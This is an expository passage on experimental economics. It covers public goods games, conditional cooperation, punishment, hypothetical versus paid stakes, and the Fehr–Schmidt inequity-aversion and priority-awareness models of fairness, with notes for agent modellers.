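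The first study had 44 subjects, all students in Zurich. Fischbacher and Gächter later repeated the procedure there with 140.

| Type | How the contribution changes with others' contributions | 44 subjects | 140 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Rises | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | Always zero | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | Rises, then falls | 14% | 12% |
| Other | No clear pattern | 7% | 10% |

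*The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2021 brain-stimulation study, reports similar proportions of conditional cooperators (54 percent) and free riders (21 percent) among subjects who received only sham stimulation.

Most conditional cooperators do not fully match what others contribute. Only 4 of the 22 in the first study always entered exactly what the others contributed, and only 12 percent of the 22 subjects' entries exceeded the others' contributions. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias.

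The rising pattern rules out some simple accounts of generosity. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that plain altruism and the "warm glow" people get from giving both predict the same contribution whatever the others do. A token always costs the contributor 0.6 and brings the other three 1.2 between them, so someone who cares only about those amounts has no reason to give more when others do. Fischbacher and colleagues leave open whether conditional cooperation is a separate motive or results from inequity aversion or a wish to return kindness.

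Researchers often summarise each person's table by its slope, meaning how much the person's contribution rises for each extra token the others contribute. *The determinants of trust* uses the slope in large, representative samples from six OECD countries, which extends the method well beyond students. The slope is convenient for modellers but discards information, such as how much a person contributes overall. A free rider and a person who always contributes all 20 tokens both have a slope of zero.

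### How incomplete matching produces decline

Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether the tables could explain the decline. Their 140 subjects also played ten ordinary rounds with changing partners, some subjects before filling in the table and others after. In each round they guessed the average contribution of the other three and earned a little extra if they were close.

On average, a subject's new guess about the others' contributions was 0.415 times what they had just contributed, plus 0.569 times her previous guess, plus 0.118. The two weights add up to almost 1, so a subject barely changes her guess when the others contribute what she expected, and expectations fall only after contributions have fallen.

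Contributions fall because people match only part of what they expect others to contribute. The average table was close to 0.956 + 0.425*x*, where *x* is the average contribution of the others. Suppose four identical players follow this formula, each starting at 8 tokens, the average first contribution in the experiment, and expecting each round to repeat the last. In round two each contributes 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4, and in round three 0.956 + 0.425 × 4.4 = 2.8. Contributions level off near 1.7, where players contribute as much as they expect from the others.

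Actual contributions fell more slowly because people revised their guesses gradually and contributed more than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the contribution in each round as 0.242 times the table entry, plus 0.666 times the guess, minus 0.473. The last column below shows the result of applying both estimates to four identical players who begin by contributing 8 and expecting 8.

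| Round | Players match others exactly | Players follow the average table | Gradual guesses, partial use of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

None of these players is a free rider, but contributions still collapse unless everyone matches the others exactly. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, replacing the real mixture of types with identical average players made little difference until the last rounds. Contributions then levelled off among the identical players but kept falling in the mixed groups.

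Their full simulation, which gives each simulated player a real subject's table, follows the average contributions very closely. This is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the rules for guesses and contributions from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. The tables are also only a rough guide to how individuals play. The correlation between how strongly a person responded to others in the table and in actual play was 0.39.

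Conditional cooperation might still last if cooperative people interacted mainly with one another. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this online with groups of 24 people, each of whom shared a public good with their neighbours in a network. Average contributions did not differ significantly between networks made of tight clusters and networks with random links. Suri and Watts then planted artificial players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, and found that people generally responded to what their neighbours gave. Clustering may fail to raise average contributions because conditional cooperators give less when their neighbours give less, as well as more when their neighbours give more.

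### Contributions to computers

All of this assumes that the tables show what people want. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tested how much people contribute when there is nobody to be kind to. Twenty subjects played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. Before every round, the experimenters told these 32 how much the computers would contribute and that their own choices would not affect it. They still contributed 29 percent of their tokens, compared with 53 percent for subjects who played with other people. If contributions made alongside computers reflect confusion, then confusion accounts for just over half of what people contribute in ordinary groups.

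When subjects played with computers, their contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent over the ten rounds, but when they played with other people, contributions fell only from 62 to 51 percent. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline. If the difference between the two conditions measures social motives, as they assume, contributions from those motives rose from 16 to 37 percent of tokens, which contradicts Andreoni's account of kindness giving way to frustration. But the experiment had only five human groups, and because these groups stayed together, players could have contributed to encourage their partners. Contributions in those groups also declined unusually little, so the experiment is a poor test of why contributions fall so far elsewhere.

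In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West applied the same idea to the contribution table. They report that people fall into the same types when their partners are computers. Many subjects said they would contribute more if the computers contributed more. Subjects cannot be fair to a program that has no use for money, so a table in which their contributions rise with their partners' is not enough to show a wish to be fair.

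The ordinary repeated game also makes it hard to tell why contributions decline, because players usually learn both what their partners contributed and what they themselves earned. Cooperators may give less because their partners' contributions disappoint them, or confused players may learn from their earnings that keeping money is more profitable. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, showed these two kinds of information separately to 616 participants in Switzerland. Contributions declined more when participants could see their earnings, and information about others had little effect.

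The main reply was Wang and colleagues' *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024). They made subjects pass a quiz before playing, then asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit if the others contribute 30. Only 2.5 percent of subjects in one study and 4 percent in another misunderstood. This suggests that earlier experimenters had explained the game badly.

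In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point to another result in the same data. In the second study, 74 percent of subjects answered wrongly when asked whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute, a question that Burton-Chellew's group had used. The correct answer is no, because that amount is always zero. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some subjects know contributing is costly but think their choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite an experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström with 2,042 participants, about 40 percent of whom failed a question similar to Wang's.

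Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang's group could not show that better instruction had reduced confusion, because it had no comparison condition with fewer quiz questions. Wang's subjects also contributed substantial amounts to computers. The rate of misunderstanding changes with the wording, for example when subjects take from a common pool instead of giving to it.

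Estimates of confusion range from under 3 percent to 74 percent, largely because researchers ask different questions. Contributions to computers are also an imperfect measure of confusion. Houser and Kurzban concede that subjects may contribute to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or because they don't believe the instructions. People may also match others' contributions out of habit from daily life, without thinking about who benefits.

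Some evidence goes against the idea that learning alone explains the decline in contributions. In Fischbacher and Gächter's study, people who had already played ten rounds did not fill in their contribution tables significantly differently from people who had not. Eighteen of the experienced subjects entered zero throughout, compared with 14 of the others. If ten rounds had taught people that free riding always pays best, the difference should have been larger. They may still have learnt to contribute less without understanding why.

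### Paying to punish free riders

Contributions follow a different pattern when players can punish one another directly. In their 2000 experiment, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could pay to assign points to any of them, and each point removed a tenth of that person's earnings from the round. If everyone is self-interested, this stage should not affect contributions, because no one would pay to punish and players would therefore have no punishment to fear.

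Fehr and Gächter found that subjects punished free riders heavily even though doing so reduced their own earnings, and that they punished more the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. Among strangers, average contributions were about a fifth of the endowment without punishment and nearly three fifths with it. In groups that stayed together, punishment raised average contributions from under two fifths to about 85 percent.

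In permanent groups, punishers may have been hoping to benefit in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter removed that motive in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) by never putting the same two people together twice. Their 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and each unit a punisher spent took three units from the target. More than four fifths of the subjects punished at least once, and in about three quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one.

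Punishment creates a second dilemma because the punisher bears the cost while others share the benefit. In the earlier example, three contributors earn 24 tokens each and the free rider earns 44. To deter him, a fine must exceed the 12 tokens he gains by holding back. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, a contributor can spend 5 to take away 15. She then earns 19 and the free rider 29, while the other two contributors still earn 24. If he contributes in the next round, everyone earns 32. The two who paid nothing gain as much from this as she does, so each contributor would rather leave the fine to somebody else.

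de Jong and Tuyls call this second-order free riding: contributing to the pool while refusing to punish those who do not. With partners who never meet again, the punisher has even less reason to pay, because only the free rider's future partners benefit. Punishment also wastes money. The fine in this example destroys 20 tokens, while one more full contribution adds 12 to the group's earnings, so the group needs two rounds of better behaviour to recover the loss.

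According to de Jong and Tuyls, none of the existing explanations of why people punish leads to stable cooperation. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents that learn only from their own rewards will keep punishing.

### Punishing people who contribute

Whether punishment enforces high contributions among people depends on where they live, although De Jong and Tuyls write that it succeeds. *Antisocial Punishment across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reported the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 participants. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a punisher again paid one token to remove three from another member.

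People punished free riders in every city. In some cities, they also punished players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which is called antisocial punishment in the study. It was rare in cities such as Boston, Nottingham and Zurich, and common in Muscat and Athens. Some groups punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, and in some cities punishment did not raise cooperation. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

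Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. This correlation across 16 groups does not establish the cause. Revenge is one plausible motive. A free rider who has just been punished may suspect the high contributors and punish them in the next round. A modeller who gives every simulated player a rule like "punish whoever contributes less than average" would reproduce the results from Boston fairly well but those from Athens badly.

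### What a modeller can use

An agent can use a contribution curve, the average contribution in each round, to forecast what people will contribute. If it shares a resource with strangers, it can expect them to provide about half of what they could at first and much less later, unless something stops the decline. It can also use contribution tables to estimate how people will respond to its own contributions. Both the curve and the tables depend on the rules of the game, and the effect of changing the rules can be hard to predict. Andreoni cites experiments in which people contributed more when the marginal return was higher, but *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports no such effect in games played once. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) reports a field experiment in Namibia in which villagers contributed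 less when they knew who was in their group, even though each person's contribution stayed secret.

Researchers can infer little about why people contribute from the curve of average contributions alone. The average can fall because fewer people contribute or because each contributor gives less, and both happened in Andreoni's ordinary game. The share of people who contributed anything fell from 80 to 55 percent, and contributors' average contribution fell from 70 to 48 percent of their tokens.

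The cause of the decline matters once an agent joins the group. De Jong and Tuyls describe players who realise that those who contribute less earn more, and so contribute less themselves. This could describe either confused people learning the game or cooperators losing patience. An agent that reliably contributes a lot could encourage disappointed cooperators to contribute more, but people who have learned that free riding pays would profit from the agent's contributions without increasing their own.

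A high contribution does not show that a player cares about fairness either. Earnings are equal both when all four players contribute everything and when nobody contributes, so the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion can account for either outcome. A player may contribute to make the group richer, or withhold only to avoid ending up with less than everyone else.

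## Questionnaires and imagined money

Experimenters who pay their subjects can study only the situations they can afford to create. With a questionnaire, a researcher can ask about €100,000 or about a shop after a snowstorm, but respondents lose nothing by giving a flattering answer. De Jong and his co-authors relied on questionnaires to build a model of fairness, so their work is a good case for examining how far such answers can be trusted.

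### Where to put the robot

De Jong's group was developing a system of robots to collect goods in warehouses. Other researchers judged such systems by measures like average waiting time. This system was meant to work on behalf of customers, so the group wanted a measure based on what people consider satisfactory.

Fifty staff and students received a drawing of a vegetable shop with a robot that fetches whatever a customer orders. In the version that de Jong and colleagues reproduce, grapes lie at one end of a ten-metre line and lychees at the other. Respondents chose where on the line the robot should wait to satisfy all customers, given that 60 percent of orders would be for the item at one end and 40 percent for the item at the other.

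To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the two items are 2 apart, the customers stand midway between them, and the robot waits at a distance *a* from the grapes, the more popular item. An order for grapes takes *a* + 1, because the robot travels *a* to the grapes and 1 to the customer. An order for lychees takes 3 − *a*. The average wait is 0.6(*a* + 1) + 0.4(3 − *a*) = 1.8 + 0.2*a*, which is shortest when the robot waits beside the grapes.

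De Jong and colleagues report that 45 of the 50 respondents rejected this position and put the robot somewhere between the grapes and the middle. Most chose a distance between 0.6 and 0.8, most often 0.6. When the researchers made the grapes more popular, respondents moved the robot closer to them, but put it right beside the grapes only when they were very popular.

The compromise at 0.6 lengthens the average wait by only about 7 percent, from 1.8 to 1.92, and shortens the wait for lychees from 3 to 2.4. The wording of the question also encouraged this choice, because someone who has to satisfy all customers may reasonably conclude that the average is not what matters. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many people would reject the shortest average wait if they were simply asked for the best position.

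### Ultimatum games on paper

The group then prepared a larger survey with an experimental psychologist and invited students and staff from three faculties of Maastricht University. Of the 170 people who replied, 160 gave usable answers, and 38 of these already knew the ultimatum game. Respondents stated what they would offer as proposers and the least they would accept as responders, for imagined sums of €10, €1,000 and €100,000. After some ordinary games, they answered again for a partner ten times poorer or ten times richer than themselves. Before this, 92 percent had assumed the partner was about as wealthy as they were.

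| Imagined partner | Average offer from €10 | Average offer from €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times poorer | about 65% | about 45% |
| No information on wealth | 45% | about 25% |
| Ten times richer | about 30% | about 15% |

Respondents offered more to a poorer partner, and many offered over half, although they could have exploited that partner's greater reason to accept a low offer. They always offered at least as much as they said they would accept themselves.

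De Jong and colleagues add that the median offer was 50 percent in all these cases. That cannot be right for the case with the lowest average, because if half of the respondents offered 50 percent or more, the average would be at least 25 percent. They may have meant the most common offer.

Offers fell steeply as the sum rose, whereas in the paid experiments larger stakes made little difference. De Jong and colleagues suggest the results differ because most high-stakes games took place in poorer countries. But those stakes were large for the people who played. Gillis and Hettler (2007), in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*, note that Cameron's Indonesian subjects played for up to three times their average monthly spending. Still, €100,000 is far more than that, so offers may really fall at such a sum, and no paid experiment is likely to settle whether they do.

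### The priority awareness model

De Jong's group concluded that inequity aversion alone could not explain these answers. In the standard function, a person's utility is her own payoff minus a penalty for earning less than others and a usually smaller one for earning more. A proposer with this utility never offers more than half, because that would cost her money and leave her with less than the other player. The function also puts the robot in the middle no matter how popular the grapes are.

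De Jong, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) therefore proposed priority awareness as a third motive, in addition to inequity aversion and reciprocity (returning kindness or unkindness). People accept that some should get more than others, just as they accept that priority mail arrives first because it costs more.

In the model, each person *i* has a priority *p*ᵢ, a single number that everyone knows, and a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much that priority matters. If the person's actual payoff is *x*ᵢ, the perceived payoff is

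perceived payoff = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ + (1 − *w*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ.

When *w* = 0, people perceive their actual payoff. When *w* = 1, they perceive their payoff divided by their priority, so a person with a higher priority perceives less from the same payoff. The modeller replaces the actual payoffs in the inequity aversion function with these perceived ones. For example, if a rich proposer has priority 1 and a poor responder has priority 4, a division of 20 to 80 looks even to both when *w* = 1, because 20/1 = 80/4.

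The weight can also be a range instead of a single value, because people tolerate small differences. Someone who wants 50 percent will probably accept 49.5 percent. A division is acceptable if every person can pick a weight from their own range that makes the utility positive. The person with the lowest perceived payoff is the first to reject, even if someone else actually receives less.

For the robot, de Jong and colleagues treat each group of customers as one person whose priority is its share of the orders, and set the payoff at 4 minus the wait. The grape customers then get 3 − *a* and the lychee customers 1 + *a*. The fair position gives both groups the same utility, which, apart from coincidences in the other parameters, requires equal perceived payoffs. With *w* = 1, this means

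(3 − *a*)/0.6 = (1 + *a*)/0.4.

Multiplying out gives 1.2 − 0.4*a* = 0.6 + 0.6*a*, so *a* = 0.6. The actual payoffs are 2.4 and 1.6, and both groups perceive 4. On the ten-metre line, the robot waits 3 metres from the grapes. A lower weight moves it towards the middle. It stands at *a* = 0.8 when *w* is about 0.32 and at *a* = 1 when *w* = 0.

### Why the fit is weak evidence

The model matches the most common answer exactly, but only because the payoff is 4 minus the wait, and De Jong and colleagues chose the 4 themselves. Using 3 would have put the robot at 0.8, using 5 would have put it at 0.4, and using 7 would have put it right beside the grapes.

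A respondent could also arrive at 0.6 without comparing the two groups. Suppose he thinks one long wait is worse than two waits half as long, and so minimises the average of the squared waits, 0.6(*a* + 1)² + 0.4(3 − *a*)². This is also smallest at *a* = 0.6. The two rules agree however popular the grapes are. Both put the robot at 3 − 4*p* until the grapes account for three quarters of orders, and right beside the grapes after that. We therefore cannot tell from the robot survey whether an answer reflects a sense of priority or a dislike of long waits.

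Another problem is that the robot's position depends on the scale used for the priorities. At *w* = 0.5, priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 put the robot at 0.73. If the modeller writes the same priorities as 60 and 40 percent, the robot moves to 0.99, almost the middle. A designer using the model needs a rule for choosing the scale.

The right priorities are even less clear in the ultimatum game. De Jong and colleagues give 1 and 4 only as an illustration, for partners whose wealth differs by a factor of ten. An offer of 65 percent to the poorer partner looks even with priorities of 1 and 4 and a weight of 0.62, but also with priorities of 1 and 10 and a weight of 0.51, so the data cannot show which pair is right. The penalties for inequality also have to change with the sum, since de Jong and colleagues estimate that both shrink as it grows.

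The researchers chose the priorities after seeing the answers and had this much freedom in choosing them, so a good fit was easy to get. A fairer test is to fix the numbers using one case and then predict another. The averages in the table allow a rough version of this test. If 65 percent looks even when the partner is poorer, then 35 percent should look even when the partner is richer. Respondents offered about 30 percent. This is encouraging, but any model that treats the two cases as mirror images would do as well.

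Inequity aversion might also explain the generous offers, without appealing to priorities, if people compare their total wealth and not just the money being divided. A rich proposer who strongly dislikes being ahead would then give a poorer partner the whole €10. The average respondent did not go that far, so this explanation would also need something to limit how much the proposer gives.

### Imagined and real stakes

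The money was imaginary, so respondents lost nothing by saying they would give a poorer stranger €45,000. De Jong and colleagues concluded that this made no important difference, because the answers resembled those in earlier games played for real money. That comparison is reasonable for €10 and an ordinary partner, but the new model is based on the other cases, for which they had no paid control group.

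Forsythe and colleagues found that pay made dictators less generous, but other researchers who compared paid and unpaid games found no significant difference. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested this online with 1,195 people in Britain, who each chose how to divide £1 with a stranger. The experimenters paid everyone in one group, a random tenth of the people in a second, and nobody in a third. They expected the unpaid answers to be more generous and more varied.

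Average gifts did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the unpaid answers were less scattered, because more of them were at or near an even split. The researchers then repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people. Those who were certain to be paid became more selfish, while those with a one-in-ten chance still behaved much like the unpaid group. A pound may be too little to make people behave differently than they do with imagined money.

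Inequity aversion can explain why unpaid answers in the dictator game cluster at an even split. A dictator playing for real money weighs what she keeps against her dislike of having more than the other player. If the money is imaginary, only the dislike remains, and even a weak dislike is enough to make her say she would give half. A modeller who fits an inequity-aversion function to unpaid answers may therefore greatly overestimate how much people mind inequality.

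Buehren and Kundt (2015), in *Imagine being a nice guy*, also found fewer egalitarian choices when they paid participants small sums. But both spiteful and generous choices became more common, so pay does not always make people more selfish. An average can hide this change because the extra spite and generosity partly cancel out.

Unpaid subjects may not realise that they are unpaid. In a further study with 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only about 30 percent of those who read that the payments were "hypothetical" understood that they would get no money. When the instructions described an imaginary situation, only 10 percent understood this. Giving depended more on whether people expected payment than on which instructions they had read. According to *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the journal version of the study, this confusion may explain why paid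 and unpaid games often give similar results. Probably no one in Maastricht expected to receive €100,000, so the problem is likely to affect smaller sums most.

There is little evidence on the ultimatum game itself. Gillis and Hettler ran four small sessions with students, who played ten rounds over $10. First-round offers did not differ significantly between the paid session and the unpaid ones. The average offer over all rounds was $4.00 in the paid session but $2.96 and $3.05 in two of the three unpaid ones, so imagined money seemed to make people less generous.

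The order of the games explains this at least as well. In the paid session, students played a public goods game before the ultimatum game. In the one unpaid session with the same order, the average was $4.09, about the same as with pay. The two low averages came from the sessions that began with the ultimatum game. Gillis and Hettler found no statistically significant difference between paid and unpaid behaviour in the public goods game, but the sessions could easily have been too small to reveal one.

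### Asking people to judge others

Researchers can also ask respondents to judge what somebody else did, which gives them less chance to flatter themselves. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys of this kind with randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair.

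Kahneman and colleagues wrote many of their questions in two versions that differed in one detail, and never put both to the same person. In Maastricht, the same people answered about ordinary, poorer and richer partners, so they could see what the researchers were varying and may have felt that their answers should change.

| What the employer does | Respondents who call it unfair |
|---|---|
| Cuts a current employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour, because others now work for $7 | 83% |
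| Hires a replacement at $7 after the employee leaves | 27% |
| Cuts wages by 5% during high unemployment, while making money | 77% |
| Makes the same cut while losing money | 32% |
| Cuts wages by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% |
| Raises wages by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, which serve as a reference, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may raise prices to cover higher costs, but not to take advantage of a shortage. Respondents were split on whether a firm may keep the savings when its costs fall, with 53 percent accepting that a table maker could keep all of them. Terms become the reference because they are normal, even if they are not especially just, so terms that seem unfair at first can later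 become the standard.

Laboratory bargaining games usually leave this out, because players who divide a windfall have no earlier price or wage to compare it with. A model based only on payoffs cannot explain the last two rows of the table, because the workers lose about 7 percent of their purchasing power in both. A modeller could explain the first two rows by giving the current employee a higher priority than the replacement, but would have to ask people first to know this was necessary.

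Questionnaires also reveal objections to how something is allocated. In Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, 191 adults in the Vancouver area ranked three ways of selling scarce football tickets by fairness. A queue was the fairest for 68 percent and an auction for only 4 percent, although an auction gives the tickets to those willing to pay most. In another survey, 74 percent objected to a shop auctioning its last popular doll before Christmas, but only 21 percent did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Much of the objection was therefore to the shop's profit, so who receives the proceeds matters when designing a system that allocates goods by auction.

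Respondents also claimed they would act on these judgements. For instance, 68 percent said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed. Respondents didn't have to do what they said, so Kahneman and colleagues ran experiments to see whether people would give up real money to punish unfairness. Students could take $5 and give $5 to someone who had earlier divided money evenly with another person, or take $6 and give $6 to someone who had kept most of the money.

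In a class where the experimenters paid only a few randomly chosen groups, 74 percent gave up the extra dollar to reward the fair person and leave the unfair one with nothing. In another class, where they paid everyone, 26 of 32 students did the same. So people will pay at least a dollar to punish a stranger who was unfair to somebody else, but we can't infer from this how many customers would really walk to the other drugstore.

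## From observed choices to a model of fairness

The results of the paid experiments seem to contradict one another. Responders in the ultimatum game give up money rather than accept an unequal split, but when nine proposers compete for one responder, the winning proposer soon keeps almost nothing. Contributions to a public good shrink round by round, yet in many places people contribute nearly everything once they can fine each other. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) sets out to explain all of these results with one utility function. It keeps the assumption that people are rational and adds that some people, but not all, will give up money to make outcomes more equal.

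### The utility function

The function starts with a player's own money and subtracts two penalties. If *n* players earn *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, player *i* has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind those who earn more, and α is the weight on it. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of those who earn less, and β is the weight on that. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps inequality from mattering more just because the group is larger.

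For example, suppose two people with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 split 10 units into 8 and 2. The one with 2 units has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and the one with 8 has 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. If both got nothing, each would have a utility of zero, so the one with 2 units would prefer no deal.

Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. They base the first restriction on a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose subjects ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, though less so. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 does not mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With β = 1 she would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, and the upper limit on β excludes this odd behaviour. The lower limit excludes people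 who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but argue that they hardly affect the outcomes of these games.

α has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars when α = 1 and 1.25 dollars when α = 4.

The function treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. This is reasonable in a laboratory where strangers get their roles by chance, but Kahneman's survey respondents judged a wage's fairness by what the worker had earned before. Fehr and Schmidt accept that only data can show whom people compare themselves with. The function also assumes that a player does not care about inequality among the other players. Multi-agent researchers later called agents that use the function Homo Egualis.

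### What rejections and offers reveal

In the ultimatum game, set the sum at 1 and let the responder's share be *s*. If *s* is below one half, accepting gives the responder a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and rejecting gives zero. The responder therefore accepts only if

*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

This acceptance threshold rises with α but never reaches one half. If *s* is above one half, the responder is ahead and accepting gives *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is always positive when β is below 1. The function therefore cannot explain why people in some small-scale societies refused very generous offers.

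A modeller can reverse the formula to calculate α from a person's threshold *t*: α = *t*/(1 − 2*t*). Someone who refuses anything below 20 percent has α = 1/3, and someone who refuses anything below 30 percent has α = 0.75. Close to an even split, small differences in the threshold produce very large differences in α. A threshold of 40 percent gives α = 2, 45 percent gives 4.5 and 49 percent gives 24.5. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most demanding people.

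Offers give less information about β. A proposer whose offer *s* is accepted gets a utility of 1 − *s* − β(1 − 2*s*). Raising the offer by one cent costs her a cent and reduces her lead by two, which is worth 2β cents to her. If β is above 0.5, she offers half even if she is sure that the responder would take less. If β is below 0.5, she offers only as much as she needs to, given the refusals she expects. An even split therefore does not show that β is high, because she may have offered half only to avoid a refusal.

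### The 1999 calibration

Fehr and Schmidt chose a few round values for the weights that would roughly reproduce ultimatum results from many studies, rather than estimating the weights person by person. The table shows these values and pairs high α with high β, as Fehr and Schmidt do in a later calculation, although the ultimatum data give only the separate distributions of α and β.

| Share of people | α | Lowest offer accepted | β | Best offer as proposer |
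|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

If proposers know how common each type of responder is but not which type they face, their best offers follow from the thresholds. An offer of 1/4, for instance, satisfies the first two types, so 60 percent of responders accept it. An offer between two thresholds gives away more than the lower one without persuading anyone else to accept. The next table shows the chance of acceptance multiplied by the proposer's utility from an accepted offer.

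| Offer | Responders who accept | Expected utility, β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 90% | **0.600** | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.556 | **0.528** | 0.489 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

Even an entirely selfish proposer offers a third. The middle type only slightly prefers offering 4/9 to a third, and would offer a third if β were below about 0.235.

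The average offer is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 4/9 + 0.4 × 1/2, or about 43 percent of the sum, which fits the usual finding of 40 to 50 percent. In the model, 70 percent of offers fall between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, compared with 71 percent in the pooled studies. But Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of β to match the offers, so this agreement does not test the model.

The model does worse at predicting rejections, which are a better check. Only the selfish proposers risk a refusal, and only one responder in ten refuses them, so the model implies that responders reject 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent of offers. In the second session of the first ultimatum experiment, real responders rejected 5 of 21 offers. Across the fifteen societies that Barr and colleagues studied, 14 percent of deals would have failed. The model may predict too few rejections because its proposers know the exact distribution of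 responders, which real proposers have to guess.

The calibration fits the dictator game less well. Because the recipient cannot refuse the offer, in the model a player with β above 0.5 gives half and everyone else gives nothing. The calibration therefore predicts that 40 percent of dictators give half and 60 percent give nothing. In Forsythe's experiment, about 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the model would produce such gifts if the penalty rose more steeply as the dictator's lead grew, as Barr and colleagues' squared penalty does.

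### Competition and free riding

The more interesting test is whether weights taken from the ultimatum game also explain behaviour in other games. In one market game, nine proposers compete for one responder. A proposer cannot prevent inequality by holding back, because if he loses, he earns nothing while the responder takes most of the money. If he bids slightly more than the rest, he earns something, and more than the other proposers. Even someone with α = 4 therefore keeps raising his bid. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder ends up with the whole sum whatever the players' weights. Roth's subjects reached this result within five or six rounds in all four countries.

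Competition among responders works similarly. If one responder will accept anything, the others gain nothing by refusing. The calibration implies that 83 percent of groups of five (1 − 0.7⁵) contain at least one person with α = 0. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept zero by the fifth and last round. Self-interest predicts the same outcome in both markets, so these results show only that inequity aversion is compatible with hard competition.

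In the public goods game, a player who has contributed less than everyone else loses 1 − *a* by contributing one more token, where *a* is the marginal return. Contributing it also reduces her lead over each of the others by one token, which is worth β to her, so she gains only if β is greater than 1 − *a*. If some of the others have contributed less than she has, the token also puts her further behind them, so her gain is smaller. A player with *a* + β below 1 therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

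Free riders also discourage those who would like to contribute. Let *k* players out of *n* contribute nothing. A contributor who holds back one token saves 1 − *a* and falls less far behind the *k* free riders, but moves ahead of the other *n* − *k* − 1 contributors. She keeps contributing only if

*k*/(*n* − 1) ≤ (*a* + β − 1)/(α + β).

With *a* = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.06. One free rider in a group of four makes the left-hand side 1/3, so she stops contributing. No other values of α and β would change this, because Fehr and Schmidt show that the right-hand side can't exceed *a*/2, which is 0.25 here. Cooperation in such a group requires all four players to have β above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, under the calibration.

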